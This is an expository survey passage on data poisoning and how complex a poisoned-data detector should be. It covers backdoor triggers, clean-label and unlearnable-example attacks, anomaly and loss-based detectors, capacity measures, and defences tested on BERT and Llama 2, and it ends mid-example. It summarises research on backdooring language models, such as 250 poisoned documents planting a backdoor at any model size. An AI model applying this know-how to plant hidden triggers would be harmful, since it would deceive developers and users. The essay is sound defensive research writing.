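# How complex should a detector of poisoned training data be?

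## Poisoned training data, detectors and capacity

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on the data does something its owner did not intend. The attacker does not have to change the model or the code that trains it. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognisers and language models.

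Few developers can vouch for all their training data, because they scrape it from the public web, take it from contractors or download datasets that strangers have assembled. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a developer who adopts a third party's dataset. The attacker controls only the data, while the defender controls everything that follows, including whether to clean the data before training. A detector is a program that goes through suspect data and flags examples for removal. How complex a model it should contain depends on some distinctions that this section sets out.

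A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker added or altered to change what the trained model does, and a clean example is one that no attacker added or altered. The victim model is the model that will be, or has been, trained on the suspect data.

### Three small cases of poison

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the standard example using MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They added copies of some digits with false labels and a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. The trained network's error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, but it almost always gave the attacker's label to digits with the bright pixel. The owner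 could not detect the backdoor by checking accuracy on their own test pictures, because none of them had the pixel. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a traffic-sign detector. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A patient person could have found those poisoned digits by comparing labels with pictures, because a seven labelled as an eight is visibly wrong. This check doesn't find clean-label poison, because its labels are correct. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) built a classifier to tell dogs from fish by retraining only the last layer of a large ready-made network on 1,800 pictures. They added one picture that looked like a dog and was labelled "dog", but the features that the network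 computed from it resembled those of one particular fish picture, the target, which was outside the training set. After training, the network classified the target as a dog, even though the target had no trigger or other alteration. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time and succeeded every time, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average.

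In both cases a few poisoned examples sit among many clean ones, whereas unlearnable examples are made by altering all the data slightly, so that models trained on it fail on normal data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Unlearnable Examples* as a way to protect people who publish photographs and do not want companies to train on them. They added noise too faint to see to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and left the labels alone. A standard network, ResNet-18, reached 94.77% accuracy on normal test pictures when trained on clean data and 19.93% when trained on the altered data, where blind guessing would give 10%. In another version all pictures of a class carried the same noise, and accuracy fell to 16.42%. The noise then served as a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the training label without the features the task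 is about. A detector that looks for outliers has no clean majority to compare examples with when all of them have been altered in the same way.

### What a detector fits, and to what

*AutoDetect* (2025), which develops a detector for military object recognition, divides defences into those that need full access to the model under attack and those that need only the data. This division is useful to an engineer protecting a pipeline, but what the detector fits, and on which examples, matters more for the question of capacity.

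A normality model learns what ordinary data look like and scores each example by how badly it matches. The score may measure surprise, such as a low estimated probability or a large distance to the nearest known example. It may also be reconstruction error, the difference between an example and the copy of it made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) built several such detectors in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They assumed that the defender could check a small part of the data by hand to get a clean reference set, and they fitted one outlier detector to each class in that set. They set the threshold at a high percentile of the reference scores, such as the 99th, and discarded every new example that scored above it.

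This filtering worked well against attacks that pushed poisoned examples far from the genuine ones. It worked much less well against flipped labels, where the attacker changes only an example's class. On a spam dataset with 20% random flips, it reduced the test error only from 0.180 to 0.149. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to flipped examples lying closer to the genuine data. They also warn that their method fails if the reference set is itself poisoned. Many defenders have no clean reference set and must fit the normality model to the suspect data, including the poison. This condition is known as contamination.

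Newer and more expressive models of normal data have not removed the difficulty. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors for text, two of which learn their own features, on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics instructions. It also tests a large language model that filters examples by grading their quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples.

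A representation outlier rule looks for examples that stand apart in a model's representation, the numerical features that the model computes from each example. The model is trained on the suspect data and is often the victim model itself. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) evaluates two such rules. Spectral signatures score examples along the direction in which the features vary most, and activation clustering sorts the features into groups. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a rule that compares each example's label with the labels of its neighbours in the representation. This can expose a poisoned picture that looks like a frog and is labelled "frog" but whose features place it among aeroplanes.

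All of these rules rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples fall into distinct groups in the model's representation. Detectors that rely on it have had mixed results. NIST reports that outlier detection in feature space has been effective for image networks, and that data cleaning in general works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than when the poison is stealthy. Poison is harder to detect in source code than in images, according to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, because code's syntax and meaning vary in more ways.

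The remaining option is a supervised detector, a classifier trained on examples labelled clean or poisoned, much as a spam filter learns from sorted mail. It can separate the two groups very well because it learns the difference between them directly. But a defender seldom has the actual attacker's poisoned examples and must imitate attacks instead, so the detector can be trusted only as far as the imitations resemble the real attack. NIST describes a related approach, a meta-classifier that predicts whether a given network has a backdoor, and so judges whole models rather than single examples. It must be trained on thousands of networks, which NIST names as its main limitation.

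### Capacity and its measures

Capacity is the range of functions a model can fit, given its size, regularisation and training time. The classical measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. A rule that flags an example as poisoned when a single number exceeds a threshold has VC dimension 1, because it can give one point either label but cannot flag the smaller of two points without also flagging the larger. A rule that flags everything inside an interval has VC dimension 2. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can divide three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen.

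Capacity matters because of a theorem that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a class of functions has finite capacity, then with enough independent examples the error on the training data is close to the error on new data for every function in the class at once. There is no such guarantee if the capacity is infinite. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller, which favours simple classes. But a class can be so limited that even its best function performs badly, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting, and point out that only the overfitting side has formal backing. Whether a class is rich enough depends on what one knows, or is willing to assume, about the problem.

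Parameter count is the most commonly quoted measure of capacity, but it is only a rough guide. A classifier that thresholds a sine wave has one adjustable number, its frequency, and an infinite VC dimension. For ordinary networks, parameter count and VC dimension are related. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that a network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. So capacity grows somewhat faster than the number of weights, and it also increases with depth.

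These figures describe what a network could express with some setting of its weights, but training may reach only part of that. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines effective capacity as the set of functions that a model and its training procedure can reach on some dataset. It increases with more units and longer training. Standard networks still have a very large effective capacity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that they fit randomly assigned labels, which they can do only by memorizing the examples.

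Regularisation is anything in training that holds a model back from fitting more complicated functions, such as a penalty on complexity added to the training error. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, could hinder a network from memorising noise without hurting its performance on real data. They also found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later, which is why training time belongs among the measures. Huang and colleagues saw the same order in poisoned data. When they added the same random noise to every picture in a class, a defender could still get a usable network by stopping training at about the fifteenth pass through the data.

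### Whose capacity?

People who describe detectors as "simple" or "complex" tend to conflate three capacities that can vary independently: those of the victim model, the detector's representation, and the detector's decision rule, which turns features or scores into a verdict of clean or poisoned.

The victim's capacity affects which attacks succeed, but not in a consistent direction. Small models are also vulnerable to backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on pictures of digits and clothing, some of which had a white square in the corner and a false label. The trained models gave the attacker's label to 97% to 100% of pictures with the square. With 5% poison, the accuracy of logistic regression on clean digits barely changed, from 0.9005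 to 0.9010. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, however, a more flexible victim was harder to poison. When they retrained only the last layer, it had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 examples, enough to fit every example, and the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average to fit the poisoned one. When they retrained all layers of another network, training changed the early layers instead, which moved the poisoned picture back among its own class and left the target where it was. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

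None of this determines the capacity of the detector, which has two parts, a representation and a decision rule, that can differ greatly in complexity. With spectral signatures, the representation may come from a network with millions of weights, while the decision rule is a threshold on one number, with a VC dimension of 1. This detector is about as simple as a detector can be if judged by its rule, but as complex as the network if judged by its representation. Conversely, a flexible classifier can work on a handful of hand-made statistics. A claim that simple detectors do well or badly is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part was simple.

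### Recall, false alarms and precision

Comparing detectors requires three numbers. Recall, R, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of clean examples that it flags. The poison share, p, is the share of the dataset that is poisoned. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, follows from these three and matters a good deal in practice.

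Suppose the dataset has N examples. Then pN of them are poisoned, and the detector flags pRN of these. The other (1 − p)N are clean, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. Divide the poisoned examples flagged by all examples flagged, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If 1% of the examples are poisoned (p), and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned examples (R) and 5% of the clean ones (F), its precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Most of the examples it flags are therefore clean. Its precision exceeds p, which flagging at random would achieve, only if R is greater than F.

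Real detectors sometimes miss that standard. *CatBack* (2025) reports results for two popular outlier detectors on poisoned tables of data. One table of census records had 520 poisoned rows and 25,528 clean ones, so p was 2%. DBSCAN, which treats points in thinly populated regions as outliers, flagged 94 of the poisoned rows and 14,204 of the clean ones. R was therefore 18%, F was 56%, and precision was 0.66%, a third of what a blind draw would give. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, flagged 520 rows, all clean.

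When p is very small, even a good detector can flag far more clean text than poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, which would divide into about 155 million pieces the length of the average poisoned document. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 1.5 million clean pieces along with the 250 poisoned ones. A developer with text to spare may be willing to discard everything flagged, but nobody can read 1.5 million pieces to find out who planted the 250.

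### Too little capacity and too much

A small calculation shows why the right complexity for a detector is not obvious. Suppose a clean example has d independent features, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and poisoning shifts only one of them by 4. Which feature the attacker chose is unknown, so the detector adds up the squares of all d features and flags examples with a large total.

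The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the total for a clean example has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Shifting one feature by 4 raises the mean of its square by 4² = 16 and leaves the other terms unchanged. The gap between the two group means is therefore 16/√(2d) clean standard deviations. The table gives this gap and the recall when the threshold lets through 99% of clean examples (F = 1%). The last column is for a detector that uses the same d features but flags an example when the largest feature, ignoring sign, is extreme.

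| Features used (d) | Gap, sum of squares | Recall, sum of squares | Recall, largest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shifted one) | 11.3 | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 12% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 1.3% | 19% |

The poison is the same in every row, and only the amount of irrelevant variation that the detector adds changes. If 1% of the data are poisoned, about half of what the one-feature detector flags is poison, compared with one in ten for the detector with 100 features. With 10,000 features, flagging is hardly better than chance. A detector that omits the shifted feature, as one with too little capacity may, has a gap of zero at any size, and its recall equals its false-positive rate at every threshold.

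The excess here is in the representation. Both rules threshold a single number, so both have VC dimension 1 in every row, but at 100 features the largest-feature rule finds more than four times as much poison as the sum-of-squares rule. It does better because the attack concentrates on one feature. If the attacker had spread a small shift over all the features, the sum of squares would have done better.

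Paudice and colleagues found something similar in real data. One of their detectors compared the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours. On the spam data, with 54 features, it was the best of the five they tried. At 20% poison, it held the test error to 0.111, against 0.195 without a defence. On pictures of digits, with 784 features, it was the worst. Its error ranged from 0.079 to 0.155 depending on the threshold, while the best detector achieved 0.070. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

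### Three views

Researchers could draw at least three conclusions about how complex a detector should be. The first is that a simple detector is enough, because poison that reliably changes a model has to be easy to learn and will therefore show up in a simple test. The second is that a detector needs rich learned representations, because poisoned and clean examples may look the same in raw pixels or words and differ only in the features of a capable model. The third, more sceptical conclusion is that capacity alone can't make a detector reliable, because any detector works only if some assumption about what the attacker has done is true.

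## The case for simple detectors: poison is often easier to learn than the task

An attacker usually controls only a small part of the training data, and that part has to change the trained model despite the rest of the data. Each example moves the model's weights only a little during training, so a few examples can have a large effect only if they all push the weights in the same direction. They do so if they share a pattern that always goes with the attacker's label. Such a pattern is far easier to learn than the difference between cats and dogs, for which no single feature is reliable. A model with little capacity, or one trained only briefly, should therefore fit the poisoned examples before it has learned much about the task. The defender can then remove the examples that the weak model has fitted.

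The claim about a shared pattern is the weakest step. Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish attack succeeded with a single poisoned picture, because it only had to change how the model classified one target. The argument suits backdoors better, since a trigger has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. Some researchers go further and assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

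### How quickly the loss falls

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly a network learns poison. They made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the pictures poisoned by a different backdoor attack, and trained a small convolutional network on each version. They plotted the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the training labels, separately for poisoned and clean pictures. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and for six of them it was almost zero on poisoned pictures after two passes through the data. The three slower ones included the attack from the dog-and-fish experiment. The loss on poisoned pictures fell faster for attacks that succeeded more often, and when the researchers raised the share of poison from 1% to 5% and 10%.

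They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid using triggers that are easy to learn, because a trigger that is harder to learn would work less often or need many more poisoned examples. In their measurements, four of six attacks succeeded almost every time with only 0.5% poison, or 250 pictures.

Li and colleagues warn against training a network for a few passes and discarding the pictures with the lowest loss as a way to find poison. Their curves show averages, and some poisoned pictures still have a high loss when the average is low. A filter that finds 98% of 5,000 poisoned pictures leaves 100, and some attacks need only 50 or 100. Training for longer makes the filter worse, because after about 20 passes the network has fitted many clean pictures too. At that point, Li and colleagues examined the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss in datasets where 10% of the pictures carried a *BadNets*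 trigger. The poisoned share of this group was 26% on CIFAR-10, 21% on a subset of ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs), and 89% on a set of traffic signs.

Li and colleagues corrected the ranking by changing the training procedure to push the loss on a picture back up whenever it fell below 0.5. This kept clean pictures from reaching a very low loss, but the network learned the poisoned ones too fast for this to keep their loss up. On all three datasets, the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were then all poisoned. The change limited how closely the network could fit the data, but didn't make the network smaller.

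Recall was still low. On CIFAR-10, the flagged 1% amounts to 500 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures, a recall of 10%. When Li and colleagues removed those 500 and retrained the network from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. When they flagged 20% of the data instead, retraining cut the attack's success rate to 11%, but at least half of the 10,000 discarded pictures must have been clean.

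Their own defence therefore trains on all the data, including the poison, and then deliberately raises the loss on the 500 flagged pictures in a last stage. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures averaged 84.8%, against 89.1% for an undefended network trained on clean data. A defender can use early loss to identify some of the poison with great confidence. That is enough to repair a model, but producing a clean dataset requires much higher recall.

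### What is linearly separable

Unlearnable examples have no clean majority, so the case for simple detectors is different. The argument is that a weak model will succeed on a dataset where it should fail, because it can predict the labels from the added noise.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested a linear classifier, the weakest model in common use. It gives every pixel a weight for each class, adds up the weighted pixels and chooses the class with the largest total. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every label right. Yu and colleagues took the noise from five attacks, without the pictures, and gave each piece of noise the label of its picture. Linear classifiers fitted 100% of the labels for four of the attacks and 91.5% for the fifth, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Yu and colleagues then added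 noise whose only special property was being linearly separable. It did as much damage as the elaborate attacks, so an easy pattern is enough by itself to make data unlearnable.

A defender cannot repeat this measurement, because isolating the noise requires the original pictures, and anyone who had those could train on them. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, therefore asked whether the poisoned pictures, with the noise still in them, are linearly separable by class label. They proved that they usually are if every picture of a class receives the same random pattern and the pictures have enough pixels.

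The proof uses the noise patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. Let d be the number of pixel values in a picture, and let v<sub>k</sub> be the pattern for class k, with each entry equal to +ε or −ε at random. A poisoned picture of class y is x + v<sub>y</sub>, where x is the original. Its score for class k is

v<sub>k</sub>·x + v<sub>k</sub>·v<sub>y</sub>

For the correct class, the second term is the pattern multiplied by itself, which gives dε². For any other class, the two patterns agree in sign about half the time, so the products mostly cancel. The first term also mostly cancels, because the signs in v<sub>k</sub> have nothing to do with the picture. What remains after cancelling grows only as the square root of d, while dε² grows in proportion to d. With enough pixels the correct class therefore wins. For N pictures in C classes, the probability that the classifier makes any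 mistake is at most

NC(2e<sup>−dε²/18</sup> + e<sup>−d/32</sup>)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 pictures, 10 classes and 3,072 pixel values per picture, and attacks on it usually change each value by at most 8/255. With these numbers the bound on the probability is several hundred thousand, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1. The pictures would have to be about 290 pixels square before the bound fell below 1. Zhu and colleagues give better evidence for CIFAR-10. They built and ran the classifier, and it labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned pictures correctly.

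Other kinds of noise can be separable by themselves but leave the dataset hard to separate. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that, for one attack, a linear classifier fitted 100% of the noise but only 62.4% of the poisoned pictures, not far above the 53.9% it fitted of the clean ones. The variation in the pictures had partly hidden the pattern in the noise. Such results can also depend on the set-up. For another attack, a linear classifier fitted 31.5% of the poisoned pictures in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiment and 97.4% in Zhu and colleagues'.

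### A test for poisoned datasets

Zhu and colleagues use separability to detect poisoning. They train either a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect dataset, and call the dataset poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%. Fitting the model requires no clean reference set. On clean CIFAR-10, training accuracy is below the threshold, at 46.5% for the linear classifier and 57.3% for the two-layer network.

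They applied the test to 30 poisoned datasets, made by altering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) or TinyImageNet, and to the three clean originals. The linear classifier missed six of the poisoned datasets and the two-layer network missed one. Neither flagged a clean one. The table shows each model's training accuracy on a selection of the CIFAR-10 datasets. The figures for noise alone are from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhu and colleagues.

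| Noise added to CIFAR-10 | Linear, noise alone | Linear, poisoned pictures | Two-layer, poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | – | 46.5% | 57.3% |
| Error-minimising | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Robust error-minimising | 100% | 78.5% | 99.4% |
| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 47.0% | 96.8% |
| Contrastive | not tested | 47.5% | 56.9% |

Neither model detected the contrastive attack. It targets models that learn from pictures without labels, so its noise may work without predicting the label. A test for easily predicted labels would then find nothing.

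The two-layer network is shallow but not small. Its hidden layer is as wide as the input, so on CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 × 3,072 weights in the first layer and 30,720 in the second. The total is about 9.5 million, nearly as many as the 11 million or so in the ResNet-18 that the attacks are meant to ruin. Its shallowness and the way it trains limit what it can fit. When Zhu and colleagues added a third layer, the network fitted clean data so well that they could no longer distinguish it from poisoned data. The test therefore needs a model that can fit the noise but not the pictures, and for CIFAR-10 that range is narrow. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a two-layer network fitted 70.1% of clean CIFAR-10, which would have put it just over the 70% threshold.

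The right threshold also depends on the task. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression, a linear classifier, labelled 90% of clean handwritten digits correctly, so a defender who applied the 70% rule to that dataset would conclude that it was poisoned. To set the threshold, a defender has to know roughly how well a simple model should do on clean data of the same kind, and three clean datasets provide little evidence of that.

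Strong augmentation, meaning heavy use of random crops, flips or colour changes during training, can make a simple detector useless. When Zhu and colleagues used it, the two-layer network reached 27.3% accuracy on data with error-minimising noise and 27.4% on clean data, so the detector could not distinguish them. Strong augmentation also works as a defence, because it destroys the easy pattern the detector relies on. A network trained this way on the poisoned data reached 75.6% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 10.1% for an undefended one.

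Because the test judges a whole dataset, it cannot identify which pictures to remove, and it will miss a small amount of poison. If the two-layer network fits every poisoned picture and still fits 57.3% of the clean ones, its training accuracy is q + 0.573(1 − q), where q is the poisoned share of the data. This exceeds 70% only when q is above 30%. For the linear classifier, q must be above 44%. A backdoor that needs 0.5% of the data would raise the two-layer network's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice.

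This insensitivity matters less than it seems for unlearnable examples. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, found that the noise in these examples does little harm unless it covers nearly the whole dataset. A network trained on only a clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.6% accuracy on test pictures, and adding the other 60% with noise made almost no difference. Accuracy collapsed only when the noise covered more than 80% of the pictures. A test that fails when less than 30% or 44% of the data is poisoned therefore fails mostly when the data are still usable.

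### Noise that a linear classifier cannot separate

Noise can make examples unlearnable without being linearly separable, although Yu and colleagues' results suggested to many readers that separability is why it works. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this with autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on neighboring values. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of this noise, a smaller share than of clean pictures, yet a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with the noise reached only 13.8% accuracy on clean test pictures. A linear classifier did about as well on pictures with the noise added as on clean ones, so the linear version of the test would miss the poison.

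This is a serious objection to any strictly linear detector. A linear classifier attaches a fixed weight to each pixel position, so it cannot use a relation between neighbouring pixels when their values change from picture to picture. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture and can respond to the same relation wherever it occurs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a two-layer convolutional network separates autoregressive noise, and they suggest that effective noise may have to be simple but need not be linear. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network, which has no convolutions, also fitted 96.8% of the poisoned pictures, so one step up in capacity from a linear model was enough to catch this attack.

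Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that autoregressive noise is less exceptional than it looks. They tested whether training on unlearnable data makes networks behave more like linear models. To estimate linearity, they measured how much accuracy a network loses when every pixel of a test picture is shifted by a small fixed amount, in the direction that a linear approximation of the network predicts will do most harm. A more linear network loses more accuracy because the approximation fits it better. They compared networks trained on half clean and half altered data with networks trained on the clean half only. At the smallest shift, 1/255, the altered data increased the loss by between 9.6 and 25.4 percentage points for eight attacks. The increase for autoregressive noise was the second largest, at 25.2 points.

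If Liu and colleagues are right, even noise that no linear classifier can detect pushes a large network towards a simpler function. The measurement is indirect, though, since a network can become easier to fool for reasons other than linearity. It is also made on the trained victim model, so a defender would have to train that model first.

### Giving the shortcut to a shallow model

If a shallow model learns the trigger first, a defender can try to confine the trigger to that model. Two lines of work do this by training a shallow model alongside the main one and throwing the shallow one away afterwards.

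*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a defence for text, called Denoised Product-of-Experts. The main model is BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify sentences, and the shallow model consists of BERT's first few layers. During training, the method combines their predictions by multiplying the main model's probability for each class by the shallow model's probability raised to a power β, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The value of β sets how much the shallow model influences the joint prediction.

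A case with two classes and β = 1 shows why this protects the main model. Suppose the shallow model has learned the trigger and gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, while the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label 0.5. The joint prediction for the attacker's label is then 0.99. The main model's training signal is proportional to the remaining error, 0.01. If the main model were trained alone, the error would be 0.5 and the signal 50 times as strong. On a clean sentence that the shallow model cannot classify, the joint prediction depends on the main model, which receives the full signal and learns the task.

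Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed sentence and a particular sentence structure) and a mixture of all three. The poison made up 5% or 20% of the data, depending on the trigger. A count of short word sequences (n-grams) might catch a fixed word or sentence, but a sentence structure can be harder to spot. On a dataset of offensive tweets, the undefended model gave the attacker's label to 98.6% of test texts with the sentence structure. A version of the defence that also allows for wrong labels reduced this to 5.0%, about the same as the 5.3% for a model trained without poison. ONION, a detector that uses the language model GPT-2 to look for out-of-place words, left it at 90.0%. The shallow layers did better than ONION here because a sentence structure can act as a trigger without any unusual words.

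The results were less uniform on other data. On news articles, the sentence-structure trigger still succeeded 11.3% of the time after the same defence, compared with 5.2% for a model trained without poison. The defence also worked on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, attack success fell from 92–100% to 7–20%, depending on the trigger.

The shallow model can also serve as a detector. Liu and colleagues needed a set of probably poisoned examples to tune their method without clean data, so they chose those on which the shallow model was almost certain of the label and the main model was not. They set strict thresholds, which favour precision over recall. Li and colleagues' method is similarly selective, flagging only 1% of a dataset.

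Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, question whether success with text carries over to images. A developer usually builds a text classifier by fine-tuning a model that already knows the language, but often trains an image classifier from scratch. In a network already trained on ImageNet, the features of CIFAR-10 pictures with a *BadNets* trigger were separate from those of clean pictures, but in a network that started from random weights, the two were mixed together.

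Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that a shallow path picks up the trigger when training starts from scratch. They added a two-layer branch from the input straight to the classifier, alongside a deeper network, and averaged the two predictions. Early in training, under each of five attacks, the branch was more likely than the main network to give the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger, and was worse at classifying clean pictures. They explain that poisoned pictures share a pattern that a few neurons can pick up, while clean pictures vary in ways that take a deeper network to learn.

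A capacity gap alone does not reliably keep the trigger out of the main network, and it helps less as the trigger becomes more complex. The branch may fail to learn a complex trigger reliably in the early passes, and the main network, which has more capacity, may then learn it instead. Zhu and colleagues therefore add penalties to the training loss that push the two paths towards different features and different predictions, and they discard the branch at the end.

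### When models learn the poison late

Everything so far assumes that models learn the poison first, but some researchers have found the opposite. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that models learning to follow written instructions learned the poison later than the clean data. Li and colleagues mention a similar result from Shen and Sanghavi (2019), whose networks were more accurate on clean pictures early in training. They point out that Shen and Sanghavi tried only simple *BadNets* attacks. This does not resolve the conflict, because *BadNets* was among the attacks whose loss fell to almost zero within two passes in Li and colleagues' own experiment.

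A simple linear classifier shows how a model can learn either the trigger or the task first. Its labels are +1 and −1, and all its weights start at zero. The task has m features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the product of each feature with the true label averages c. The trigger is one more feature, equal to t on poisoned examples and zero elsewhere. The attacker has poisoned a share p of the data and given those examples the wrong label.

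The first step of training sets each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That is c for each task feature, if one ignores the small effect of the poison on it, and pt for the trigger. How well the model now fits an example depends on its margin, the score multiplied by the label. The average margin of a clean example is proportional to mc². On a poisoned example the trigger contributes pt², but the task features still point to the true label and subtract mc². The model therefore fits poisoned examples better than clean ones only if pt² − mc² exceeds mc², which means

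pt² > 2mc²

If mc² is 0.25, a trigger in 10% of the data needs a strength t of at least 2.2, and one in 0.1% of the data needs at least 22. Triggers are learned late if they are rare or faint, or if the task is easy. The rule agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the loss on poisoned pictures falls faster when there are more of them. For clean-label poison, the task features add mc² instead of subtracting it, so the poisoned examples are ahead from the start.

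The calculation assumes that the model has not yet learned any of the task. If it can already do the task and gives clean examples an average margin of M, mislabelled poisoned examples start at −M, and the trigger has to make up a gap of 2M. This probably explains much of what Wan and colleagues saw. A language model has already learned a great deal before instruction tuning, so it can handle many clean examples almost at once, while the answers in poisoned examples conflict with what it has learned. Liu and colleagues' shallow layers also came from a pretrained model and still learned the trigger, but their classifier had to learn a new set of labels from the start, and at least 5% of their data was poisoned.

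The linear model doesn't account for which patterns are easy for a given network to learn. Class-wise random noise, the kind in Zhu, Yu and Gao's theorem, is trivial for a linear classifier to learn, but Huang and colleagues found that a network can learn to recognise the pictures before it comes to rely on the noise. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's tests, a ResNet-18 trained at the usual learning rate ended with 11.0% accuracy on clean test pictures, but its highest accuracy at any point in training, at any of several learning rates, was 79.3%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw the same early peak with both random and autoregressive noise. How early a model learns the poison therefore depends on both the model and the poison, and a linear detector may easily learn noise that a convolutional victim network learns late.

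A simple detector can still catch poison that the model learns late, because a poisoned example has an unusually high loss until the model fits it. But the defender has to know whether to look for high or low losses. A filter that removes the examples with the lowest losses would keep this poison and discard the easiest clean examples. A filter that removes both the lowest and the highest losses would discard more clean data, and would still miss the poison if applied while the poison's loss was in the middle of its fall from high to low.

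## A flexible detector can learn the poison too

When a weak model fits poison early, the defender can look for examples that are unusually easy to fit. With a normality model, the defender instead flags examples that the model fits badly, and misses the poison if the model has learned to fit it too.

Autoencoders, which score examples by reconstruction error, show how this happens. The encoder turns each example into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the example from the code. The error is usually the squared difference between the example and its copy, summed or averaged over pixels or other features. Training doesn't require labels or examples of an attack.

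The method relies on the network rebuilding ordinary examples well and unusual ones badly. Designers usually make the code much shorter than the example, and this bottleneck is meant to stop the network from passing everything through unchanged. Too much capacity can still defeat the detector in two ways. If the training data contain poison, the network may memorise it and learn to rebuild it too. The network may also become so good at rebuilding that it copies inputs unlike any in its training data, including poison it never saw. Training on clean data prevents memorisation of poison but not copying.

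### A linear autoencoder worked by hand

A linear autoencoder only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. When fully trained, it gives the same reconstructions as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, keeps the top k and discards the rest. An example's reconstruction error is its squared distance from the average along the discarded directions. The number of directions kept, k, sets the detector's capacity.

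Suppose clean examples vary independently along 100 directions, with variance 1/j along the jth. An attacker shifts 1% of the examples by 3 along another direction, in which clean examples do not vary. The defender has no clean reference set and fits PCA to all the examples, including the poisoned ones.

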